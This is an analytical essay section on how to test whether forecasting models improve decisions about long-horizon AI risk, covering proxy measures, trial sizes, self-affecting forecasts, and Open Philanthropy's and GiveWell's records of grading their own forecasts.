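### Scoring projects whose aims are decades away

A project meant to reduce the risk from AI in the 2040s will have no final result when the trial ends, so the foundation has to score an earlier result, such as whether a safety technique works in tests or whether a government adopts a proposal. It could also ask evaluators to judge every disputed project five years later, without telling them whether the panel or the model had favoured it.

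*Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* suggests supplementing ordinary grantmaking with a faster version, in which forecasters predict what such evaluators will eventually conclude. The foundation would have an answer before it spends the money, but someone would still have to do some of the later evaluations to check the forecasts.

The trial must run longer if the evaluators' ratings are an imperfect measure of a project's real benefit. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, an improvement of half a standard deviation in real benefit will appear as only a quarter of a standard deviation in the ratings. The trial would then need about 500 disputed cases instead of 126, which would take one foundation 17 years, or five foundations together just over three.

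A more serious objection is that an early measure can mislead. In 2022 GiveWell, which directs donations to global health programmes, made a grant of about $65m for chlorine dispensers that let households treat their drinking water. The charity's routine monitoring suggested that people were using them. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* reports that independent surveys later found only about a third as many users as expected, and GiveWell did not renew the funding. Similarly, an AI safety project could produce many papers and meetings with officials without making any system safer.

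GiveWell's experience also suggests checking the routine measure independently on a sample of projects. That works for water because a surveyor can test it for chlorine. Nobody can yet check whether a project has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe in 2045, so a trial of this kind can show only that the model improves progress towards goals that evaluators think will help.

Accuracy on short-term questions is another doubtful substitute. In the institute's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so their scores couldn't show which view was right. Old forecasts are of limited help too. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts of 10 years or more and learned little, partly because many were too vague to judge. Modellers can make today's forecasts easier to judge later by stating exactly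 what would make each one wrong.

### Choices made only once

A government may decide only once whether to require licences for training powerful AI. It can't randomize hundreds of such decisions, but it can test how well a forecasting model helps people make them.

One way is the paired comparison described earlier, in which two teams work on the same brief and only one uses the model. An editor should put both reports into the same format so the outside experts who score them can't tell which team had the model. As few as 13 briefs could be enough, and they could come from more than one government. The result would be evidence of weak effectiveness in Clemen's sense.

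Another test is to ask several groups of modellers to advise on the same choice without consulting each other. If three groups recommend different options, the advice depends on who builds the model. If they agree, the method is at least consistent, since three groups choosing at random among four options would all agree only one time in 16. They could still all be wrong, particularly if they used the same data. The test should compare recommendations rather than dates, because forecasts of 2030 and 2036 may support the same policy.

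Differences within a group are also useful. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that one forecaster lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent because he thought the model was overconfident. The project published both figures, so others can check later whether his judgment improved on the model. A few dozen such adjustments might show whether judgment generally helps, though one would prove little.

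Teams can also work on historical decisions using only information from before the decision date. The outcomes are already available, but most people know roughly what they were. Organizers can disguise the case, or use an AI system trained only on text from before the date, provided no later text was included by mistake. They also have to choose cases without considering how they turned out. If all the cases concerned AI over the past few years, a model that always predicted faster progress than the experts did would look excellent. But experts in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress on some other technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

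Success on a historical brief doesn't guarantee success on decisions about advanced AI, when a government is under pressure and the technology is new. Some people will say these decisions are therefore too unusual for such tests to apply, but that objection applies equally to expert judgment, which has no record on them either. A government has to rely on either models or experts, so it is better to know which works on the closest cases available. The objection is stronger against claims about how large the benefit would be.

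### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack within two years, the government tightens security in response, and no attack happens. The forecast may have been wrong, or the added security may have prevented the attack. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, for instance if a prediction of rapid progress attracts investment.

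Modellers can make conditional forecasts, such as a 60 percent risk without new security rules and a 15 percent risk with them. The institute's chief executive says such forecasts are often the most helpful to decision-makers. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can score the forecast for the other, and a modeller who wants the rules could exaggerate the risk of going without them. A government can check both forecasts if it introduces the rules in a randomly chosen group of agencies first.

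That isn't possible for a worldwide event such as the arrival of an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project now gives dates on the assumption that nobody slows AI down, so a successful campaign to slow it would also make those dates impossible to score. Modellers can keep some forecasts sealed until the date has passed. They can also score inputs that a single report is unlikely to affect, such as how many chips companies bought last quarter, but neither step solves the problem for the forecasts that matter most.

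### How funders have graded their own forecasts

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed 2,850 forecasts that staff at the funder Open Philanthropy had made about its grants, such as a 70 percent chance that a group would have staff in two more countries by a certain date. Of the 1,345 forecasts that had come due, staff had scored 743 as true or false. The average squared error on those was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time.

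The staff's calibration was fairly good, but they were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto reports a colleague Luke Muehlhauser's intuition that doing so takes research into each question, whereas staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. Events they considered more than 90 percent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though that group contained just eight scored predictions. Staff usually scored their own forecasts, which could have made the results look better than they were.

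*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar pattern in 198 GiveWell forecasts with known results, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Likely events happened somewhat less often than staff expected, and unlikely ones somewhat more often. Staff were also too optimistic about how quickly projects would move. They couldn't score some forecasts on time, including one that the chlorine dispensers would prove cost-effective, because they hadn't done the necessary analysis. If troubled projects tend to produce data late, the forecasts a funder has scored will make its judgment look better than it is.

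Forecasts commissioned from outsiders can also be slow to score. Open Philanthropy paid for 111 questions about AI progress in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

The best evidence of influence on funding comes from a different practice, red teaming. In 2023 GiveWell staff looked for faults in their own analysis of four leading charities. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that this led to about $37m of grants in 2024 that GiveWell would not otherwise have made, and prevented about $20m that it would have, out of a total of about $340m. Most of the change came from comparing several sources of data on disease instead of trusting one. Another correction cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of mosquito nets by 20 to 25 percent but changed no decisions,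 so the size of an error alone does not show whether correcting it will change funding.

These figures are still GiveWell's own estimates of what it would have done, and its reviews of past grants can also contain mistakes. GiveWell corrected an error in the impact estimates in *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) 12 days after publication. It found and disclosed the error itself, which is a reason to trust its other reviews more, but an outside check would be better.

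Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026 but continued some forecasting grants through other funds. The closure is not evidence that forecasts fail to improve decisions, because a funder can stop supporting a field for many reasons. The foundation's own database of predictions could have provided better evidence, but at the time of Prieto's 2022 review it covered only approved grants, and staff wrote the predictions as part of the recommendation. The foundation could have tested whether forecasting changed its grants by recording each officer's intended choice before the forecast and also following up on rejected proposals.
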